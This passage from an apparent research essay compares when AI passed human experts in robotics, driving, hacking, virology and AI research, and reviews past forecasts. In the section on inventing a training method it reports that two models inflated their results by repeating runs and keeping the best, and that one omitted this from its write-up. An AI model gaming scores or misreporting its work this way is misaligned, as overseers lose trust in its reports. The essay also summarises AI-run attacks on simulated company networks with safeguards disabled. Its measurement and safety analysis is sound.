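| Nagao | Women's 195 | No | 100% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | No | 0% |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine, perhaps because Shiomi played on two days. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The estimate for men looks generous, since Ace lost matches to three men who had never ranked above 99th.

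The players were also playing against Ace for the first time, and people may find weaknesses with practice, as a few teams did against OpenAI Five. So Ace has exceeded many professionals, but there is no good evidence yet that it exceeds the best.

Ace's developers used simulation for both serves and rallies. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) describes a system that plans serves in a simulator and runs them unchanged on the real robot. For rallies, the developers trained a network by reinforcement learning on simulated shots, but they based those shots partly on real matches. Sony AI explains that Ace had to play increasingly strong people to collect examples of how they play. Those matches also provided data for improving the simulated physics.

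Competing with professionals required a suitable body as well as better software. The ball often spends less than a quarter of a second in the air between shots, and Mukai and colleagues found that no commercial robot could move fast enough over a large enough area. They built a custom arm on a sliding base, cut the weight of four parts from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms, and fitted stronger motors. The racket can reach 22 metres a second, and the robot can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds.

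Humanoid robots still get more help seeing the ball. At a Beijing competition in August 2026, they relied on ten cameras around the table rather than onboard cameras, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

### Driving

Driving has continuous controls too, but it is much less contained than a race. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analyzed 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower.

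The human figure comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%, so the adjustment doesn't explain most of the gap. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes.

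Waymo's injury crash rate is compared with that of average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for expert drivers on the same streets. To match Waymo, a skilled professional would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. AI has therefore exceeded ordinary drivers at avoiding injury on city streets, but it's unclear whether it has exceeded the best drivers.

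The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo had serious trouble in autumn 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but within days three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways by restricting the company's permit. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed lanes and the other over cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety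 Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't contradict its record on city streets. But they show that a system can be much safer than people on average and still handle an unusual situation badly. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall to fix the same kind of error.

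Rare events also make feedback slow. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a self-driving car would have ten such crashes in about 48 million miles, so a developer can't learn to prevent them by trial and error on real roads.

### Household robots

Robots are much worse at housework than at racing a champion, even though housework looks easier. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They assume a human level of 100% because people do these tasks routinely, but they don't measure it.

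A single success rate is hard to interpret without the list of tasks, since a robot might do well at wiping tables and always fail at making beds. The rate also depends on how long the tasks are. A robot that completes each step of a chore 90% of the time would finish a 20-step chore only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time. A low success rate for whole chores could therefore coexist with fairly good performance at most steps, and could rise quickly if each step became more reliable.

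Homes lack most of what helped the racing drones. A race course has the same gates on every lap, but kitchens differ and people move things around. A simulator for housework has to cover cloth, water and food as well as rigid objects. Housework also has no score as precise as a lap time, even if a person can easily judge the result. A program might use a camera to check whether a shirt is folded, but rewarding each useful movement along the way would be harder.

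### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and catching food for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die before they reproduced. People have done written arithmetic for only a few thousand years, far too short a time for evolution to make us good at it. Folding a shirt feels easy because we don't notice most of what our brains do to make it possible.

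If this is right, how well people do a task helps determine when AI exceeds them at it. A person may need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, so even a cheap calculator can outperform them. Handling objects is one of the things people do best, so a robot has to meet a higher standard. That standard is especially high for household work, because nearly every adult is an expert at it.

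Drone racing fits this account because humans didn't evolve to steer aircraft with two small sticks while watching video. Table tennis relies more directly on our evolved ability to track and hit moving objects, and robots began beating professionals at it about four years after Swift's races. But table tennis required a new machine, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution caused the delay.

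Persuasion is harder to explain with Moravec's argument. People have presumably been trying to influence one another for as long as they have had language, which is much longer than they have done mathematics. We might therefore expect expert persuaders to be harder to beat, yet AI exceeded them in typed conversation a year before it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A defender could reply that language is still recent compared with vision and movement. But the huge archive of written text seems a simpler explanation for AI's early success. No comparable archive exists of the forces and joint movements people use to do chores.

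### How to tell the explanations apart

Several explanations predict that robots will lag behind, but they differ on what should reduce the gap.

| Possible cause of the lag | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The human bar is high | With similar robots and data, AI exceeds people sooner at physical skills that are new to our species |
| There are few stored examples | The same robot improves greatly when it learns from many more recordings |
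| Real trials are slow and costly | AI masters the task in an accurate simulator long before it does so in the world |
| The hardware is inadequate | A skilled person who controls the same robot remotely also fails |
| Rare cases are dangerous | AI does better than people in ordinary conditions, and its failures cluster in unusual ones |

The existing cases provide some of this evidence. Swift and the pilots flew equivalent drones, so hardware couldn't have given either side much of an advantage in the air. In table tennis, hardware clearly mattered, but Sony AI also enlarged Ace's networks, improved its simulator and sped up its ball detection between the 2025 and 2026 matches. Sony AI could separate these effects by running the new software on the old arm and the old software on the new one.

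The remote-control test would be especially useful for household robots. If people could do most chores through a robot's cameras and grippers, its hardware would be good enough, and the problem would lie in perception, planning or control. Remote operation would also produce recordings for training, so the same project could test whether more data helps. Some physical tasks don't need a robot, because a person can do the manual work, as when a novice follows an AI's instructions in a laboratory.

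Waymo's record fits the rare-case explanation, since its cars do well on ordinary streets but have repeatedly failed at closed freeway lanes. It is harder for rare cases to explain why household robots fail at 88% of routine tasks. A shortage of data or practice is a more likely cause.

None of these explanations depends on continuity alone. Discreteness helped older programs that searched through lists of legal moves, but programs that learn from small adjustments don't need such a list. Researchers could test how much discreteness still helps by training the same simulated robot twice, changing only whether its controls are continuous or limited to a fixed set of settings. The earlier experiments with Doom and the toy steering task took this approach and got mixed results, so the effect may depend on the task and the learning method.

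## In what order have dangerous capabilities arrived?

AI passed experts on written virology questions in April 2025 and at typed persuasion in experiments that started in October 2025. It roughly matched experts on self-contained hacking exercises in spring 2026, and by autumn it was designing some AI experiments more efficiently than experts did. None of these is a complete dangerous capability. There is still no good evidence that AI exceeds experts at attacking a network that people are defending, at hands-on laboratory work or at inventing new methods for AI research.

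A program that lets thousands of amateurs do the work of an average professional may cause more harm than one that beats the best professional. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it, as well as comparing AI with experts. Governments also track real attacks. The same capability can have quite different arrival dates depending on the measure.

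### Hacking as a task

At almost every step, a hacker can type any command or write any program, so the action space is practically unlimited, and most commands achieve nothing. But the target computer responds within moments, and it is usually obvious whether a break-in attempt has worked. Developers can let a model attack a copy of a system, then restore the copy and repeat this as often as they like. Models can also learn from the huge amounts of code and many reports on old security flaws on the internet. The size of the action space therefore predicts that AI will exceed human experts at hacking late, while the fast feedback and plentiful data predict that it will do so early.

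This description fits an exercise better than a real operation. An attacker can't restore a victim's network and try again. Defenders may notice an intruder and keep quiet, so a careless step can look like a success for days. An operation also takes many steps, and failing at one can end it. Finding a flaw and running a whole attack are therefore different tasks, and AI may exceed experts at them at different times.

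### Self-contained hacking exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. "Expert-level" describes the difficulty of the tasks, and without a pass rate for human experts, we can't tell from these figures when AI first exceeded human experts.

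AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* offers a closer comparison, estimating how long each cyber task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

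In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But in spring 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

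On these exercises, AI had at least roughly matched experts by spring 2026. The human baseline is limited because AISI has only a few expert timings for the six longest tasks, and the timings don't measure how often experts would fail. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the exercises can't show how models would do on longer ones.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a small company's network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

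If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, succeeding six times in ten would require getting each step right about 98.4% of the time. In practice, a model can notice a failed step and try something else, and quick feedback helps it do so. In both ranges, the attacker began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

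AISI's next test was much harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, failed every time.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

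This is the best evidence so far that AI can run most of an attack by itself, but the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to alarms, and AISI had to turn off one standard defence for technical reasons. Zorz reports that a setup mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no real users, and ran no cloud services, which most organisations depend on.

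The headline results compare the models with one another, not with human attackers. A skilled human team might also succeed every time, perhaps faster. AISI would need to test human experts on the same network, with the same starting point and goal, to determine when AI first exceeds them.

### Finding flaws and using them

Evidence from real attacks differs from the results on the ranges. In early November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. AI was already helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise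 in attackers' use of flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software, intended for authorised security tests, that lets AI agents run much of an attack. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The attacks were easy to detect, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of them.

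The two statements are compatible because finding new flaws and exploiting old ones are separate activities. A researcher who finds a flaw can often confirm it in minutes on a copy of the software, then tell the developers, who fix it for everyone. An attacker doesn't need a new flaw if thousands of organisations have left old ones open. So AI had begun to do noticeable harm through hacking by doing routine work cheaply and without tiring, although it had not been shown to outperform expert attackers.

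The NCSC attributed the rise partly to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that the best of these for hacking, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Open-weight models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Attackers who depend on open models therefore get a capability some months after AISI first measures it in a closed one.

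In December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC used stronger language. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI models' progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Virology on paper

Help with biological weapons can mean answering a question, designing something on a computer or guiding a person's hands in a laboratory. These tasks differ in their choices and feedback. A multiple-choice question has few possible answers, and an examiner with an answer key can mark it immediately. In a laboratory, people choose materials, amounts, timings and movements, many of them on continuous scales. They may wait days to learn that something has gone wrong, and longer to find out why. Published research gives models plenty of text about biology, but much of experienced scientists' laboratory technique has probably never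 been written down.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers the written part. Its questions are about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, and they leave out explicitly hazardous material. In April 2025 the test's paper reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. The model outscored 94% of the virologists.

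*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 172 of the 279 questions need an image and that the experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

The experts' low scores partly reflect strict marking. A question may have several correct answers, and a person has to select all of them and nothing else. If an expert judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). An expert could therefore score near 22% and still know a lot about virology. The model was marked the same way, so the comparison is fair.

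AI can also give beginners some of this advantage. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with AI models to novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based tests, including the virology one. After adjustment for other differences, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but it didn't help on one virology test with long written answers.

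### Virology in the laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help in a real laboratory found much less. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

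The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

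The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have had less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

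The AI group showed some signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed the step.

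The models helped most where a person needed a standard set of instructions. They were less useful in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials, which they often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video shows how someone holds and moves the equipment, which is hard to learn from text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

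### Why the test and the trial disagree

The written test compared AI with experts, while the laboratory trial compared novices with and without AI. A model could outscore most virologists on the test and still be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory. A test question describes the problem clearly, but a beginner whose experiment fails has to describe it to the model, and may miss the important detail, describe it inaccurately or not know what to ask.

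The difference in feedback also affects training. A developer can mark a million written answers quickly, but marking a million attempts to grow cells would require a million sets of cells. Robots or cheap sensors might eventually speed this up. Until then, AI will probably improve faster at answering questions about laboratory work than at guiding people through it.

Both results are also old. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones now exist. These may give more accurate advice or interpret photographs better, and people have more practice using them. The trial found no large practical benefit that summer from models that had outscored experts on a written test, but it can't show whether today's models would provide one.

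### Designing AI experiments

Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could speed up the development of every other capability. Its action space is unlimited, since a researcher can propose any experiment. Some feedback is quick, as when a program scores a small model on a fixed test, but learning whether an idea works in a large model may take weeks and a lot of money. Papers and code record many methods that worked, but fewer ideas that failed and less about how researchers decided what to try.

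*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when the problem and the score are given. Its eight new tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. On each task, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not decide the outcome.

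Human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The 24 people were spread across eight tasks, so each baseline is the best of about three people's attempts.

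The main measure is a multiplier, the computing time an expert used divided by the time a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably exceeded the experts, but perhaps only slightly. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

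Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which ignore computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The models seem to have become much quicker at reaching good results but to have improved more slowly at surpassing them.

Experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

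Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of feedback, because only the information about the score changed. But with four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts worked with the score visible.

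### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a second test, by Epoch AI, that required more originality. Models had to invent a new way to improve a trained language model, and Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

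Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which raises the score even when the method is useless. Both recognised this in their own records, yet GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Rewarding such scores in training would teach models to exploit noise.

The two evaluations reached opposite results partly because they set such different tasks:

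| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a given score | Invent a training method |
| Chip time | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Who writes the code | A separate AI agent | The model under test |
| Human baseline | Best attempt by recruited experts on each task | One successful published method |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 15% of the human method's gain |

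The human baselines differ as much as the goals. Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already succeeded. Other researchers had presumably spent similar effort on ideas that failed and were never published. A typical expert with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have invented nothing useful. The evaluation therefore shows that these two models couldn't match a good discovery, but it doesn't show that they are worse than an average researcher.

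In TasteVal, AI exceeded experts at a kind of research in which combining known components skilfully was enough, without inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of AI's solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the published literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, though 72% of them combined known components in new ways.

The evaluations also tested different models. Opus 5.5 did best on TasteVal, but Epoch AI's main result came from GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in Epoch AI's tests, but it had probably memorised the human method from its training data. This problem will recur, because each new generation of models will have been trained on the discoveries used to test the last one.

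Measuring how well models can do AI research is also becoming harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) did not consider its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, though it judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' latest results, from November, describes such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### What developers have declared

AI companies publish capability thresholds at which they will add safeguards, and the dates when they act on those thresholds form another timeline. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity.

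All three decisions were precautions. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but had not concluded that it had. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence in both of its cases.

A precautionary declaration is meant to come early. Suppose a company makes one and adds safeguards whenever it sees a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If its estimates are accurate, four out of five of those models won't have the capability. This may be sensible, because adding safeguards too early does far less harm than adding them too late. But the date of the declaration is a poor estimate of when the capability arrived.

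The biology declarations show how large the difference can be. Anthropic and OpenAI made them during the same few months that novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were using the two companies' models in the laboratory. The novices showed no significant gain on the core tasks. The trial was too small to prove the precautions unnecessary, and it tested only one possible route to harm.

These thresholds also don't measure whether AI exceeds experts. The biology thresholds concern help for non-experts, so a model could reach them while knowing less than a good virologist, or beat most virologists on a written test without reaching them. The date a threshold is declared reached also depends on the company, since each one writes its own definitions, chooses its own tests and usually decides only when it is about to release a model.

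For AI research, the available judgements suggest the opposite. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for self-improvement. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's AI research thresholds as not reached.

Judged by declarations alone, the order would be biology, hacking and then AI research. AI has also measurably exceeded human experts in that order, but only on written questions in biology, self-contained exercises in hacking and experiments with a clear score in AI research.

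### Which predictor fits the order?

Adding persuasion, and separating the parts that AI has mastered from those it hasn't, gives the following comparison:

| Task | When AI matched or passed experts | Length of one attempt | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions | April 2025 | Minutes | Against a key, immediately |
| Typed persuasion | From October 2025 | About 14 minutes | By asking people, with much noise |
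| Hacking exercises | Spring 2026 | Up to 12 hours | By the computer's response, immediately |
| AI experiments with a clear score | Autumn 2026 | Up to five days | With a program, in minutes |
| Laboratory virology | Not shown | Up to eight weeks | By waiting for results, often for days |
| Attacks on actively defended networks | Not shown | Days or longer | Partly, since defenders may stay hidden |
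| Inventing a training method | Not shown | 3,000 hours of chip time | With many costly and noisy training runs |

Action-space size explains little of the order in which these capabilities arrived. A language model chooses from the same vocabulary in all four tasks it has mastered, so if each token counts as an action, size predicts that all four capabilities would arrive together. If we count the answers a person could give, a virology question with five statements has only 32, while the other three tasks have no practical limit. Size then correctly predicts that virology came first, but it doesn't predict the order of the other three.

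Feedback quality predicts the order well within each field. AI mastered written biology before laboratory biology, hacking exercises before defended networks, and scored experiments before invention. Feedback quality predicts the order across fields less well, because by that measure persuasion should have come last of the four. People's opinions are much noisier than a computer's response, yet AI passed expert persuaders before it matched expert hackers.

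The stored-data explanation fits persuasion better, since models had a vast archive of human argument to learn from. It also fits the late arrival of laboratory skill, which text records poorly, and of invention, which by definition has no stored answer. But it doesn't clearly predict that hacking exercises would come after virology questions, because much code and security research is public too. Nobody has measured how much relevant data exists for each task, so this explanation is easy to adjust to fit the results.

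AI surpassed human experts on the four tasks in order of attempt length, shortest first, and the three tasks it hasn't mastered are mostly longer still. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four tasks in random order would match perfectly one time in 24, and someone could have looked for several other patterns after seeing the results. Longer tasks also tend to have slower feedback and fewer complete examples to learn from, so length may be a proxy for both.

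Some of the dates may also be too late, because each is the date of a test and AI may have passed experts earlier. This is especially likely for persuasion, because a 2024 model did about as well as experienced debaters when Belluzzo and colleagues tested it. If persuasion came before the virology questions, length would no longer match the order perfectly, feedback would match it even less well, and stored data would match it slightly better.

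The tasks without a date are also the hardest to test. A scored exercise can show within days that AI has passed experts. Comparing AI with experts at attacking a defended network or developing a new research method would require recruiting strong human teams, giving them the same resources and waiting for the results. AI could therefore pass experts at these tasks well before anyone has measured it.

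## How should the order of future capabilities be forecast?

Several groups have tried to predict which human skills AI would master first. Their most consistent mistake was expecting AI to master manual work before mathematics, writing and persuasion. The more successful forecasts were based on what a model could learn from and how quickly its answers could be checked.

### Creative and social work were supposed to come last

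In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers would become able to do each of 702 American occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then took nine measures of every occupation from a US government database, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires, and used a statistical model based on these measures to extend the 70 labels to the rest.

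Frey and Osborne read the resulting probabilities as a rough timeline. Most drivers, office staff and factory workers would be at risk first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and jobs that depend on creativity or social skill would come last.

Frey and Osborne expected dexterity to be automated before creativity and social intelligence, but so far the reverse has happened. AI out-persuades champion debaters in typed conversation and has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, while robots still fail at most household tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Frey and Osborne were forecasting the automation of whole jobs, and a public relations specialist does much more than argue by text. They were also right that cluttered homes would be hard for robots.

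Their statistical check couldn't have caught the mistake. When they held back half of the hand labels, the model scored nearly 0.9 at predicting them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But this only shows that the labels were consistent with each other. If all the labellers wrongly thought persuasion was hard for computers, the model would reproduce their error.

Frey and Osborne gave a better clue in the same paper, writing that a computer could in principle make subtle jokes if it had a rich enough database and a way to measure how subtle its jokes were. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they noted that both now existed. They still expected AI to struggle with unstructured physical work, relationships built in person and radical originality, where nobody can say in advance what to optimise for. They also suggested, wrongly, that language models might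 already be close to their upper limit.

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed features that make a task, rather than a whole job, suitable for machine learning. These included large digital datasets, clear feedback, no need for long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge, and no need for special dexterity. Data, feedback and dexterity have held up well as predictors, but long reasoning has not, since models now write proofs that run to millions of lines. Brynjolfsson later admitted that generative AI had surprised him, because he had expected creativity and technical skill to protect people from automation.

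### The survey that put laundry before theorems

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016. The survey asked when AI would be able to reach each of 32 milestones, which makes it unusually easy to score. These are six of the median answers:

| Milestone | Expected after | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | Feasible by February 2023 |
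| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 8.2 years | Reached by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 9.6 years | Reached around 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 33.8 years | Almost certainly reached by 2026, since models now solve much harder problems |
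| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 43.4 years | The proving had largely arrived by 2026, but people still choose many of the problems |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry about 38 years before AI produced publishable mathematics. AI reached the proving part of the mathematics milestone more than 30 years earlier than forecast, while the laundry forecast was too optimistic.

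The survey's forecasts were better overall than these examples suggest. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* checked all 32 milestones in February 2023 and counted ten as reached, close to the roughly nine that the researchers' answers had implied. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, which is only a little below the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Shuffling the dates among the milestones raised the score to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which would come first.

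The published results can also be used to test the predicted order more directly. The researchers had given eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached by then, and AI had reached four of those eight and six of the other 24. If we pair each milestone AI had reached with each one it hadn't, the researchers had predicted an earlier date for the reached milestone in 61% of pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would get 50%, and with so few milestones the difference could easily be chance.

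The scoring found that AI had progressed faster than expected at text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the delay in games was probably due to lack of effort. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players within three years. It hadn't, and according to the scoring, the main reason was probably that no laboratory had seriously tried. A forecast about what is feasible can therefore look wrong because nobody has seriously tried to do it.

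### Decades out on mathematics

Experts in later surveys made similar mistakes about mathematics. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which an American institute offered a million dollars each. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated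 it* (2026) reports that AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Opinions can also change quickly without becoming accurate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved up by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Yet in December 2024, researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054, slightly later than they had forecast a year before.

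That last figure comes from Todd, who compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests it would have worked well to assume that what these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd reports his own forecasting errors. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new ones. He also predicted that models would score 23% on a difficult programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's time horizon for an 80% chance of success. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which models reached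 in April, while his forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

He gives two main reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the old rate. He also misread low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

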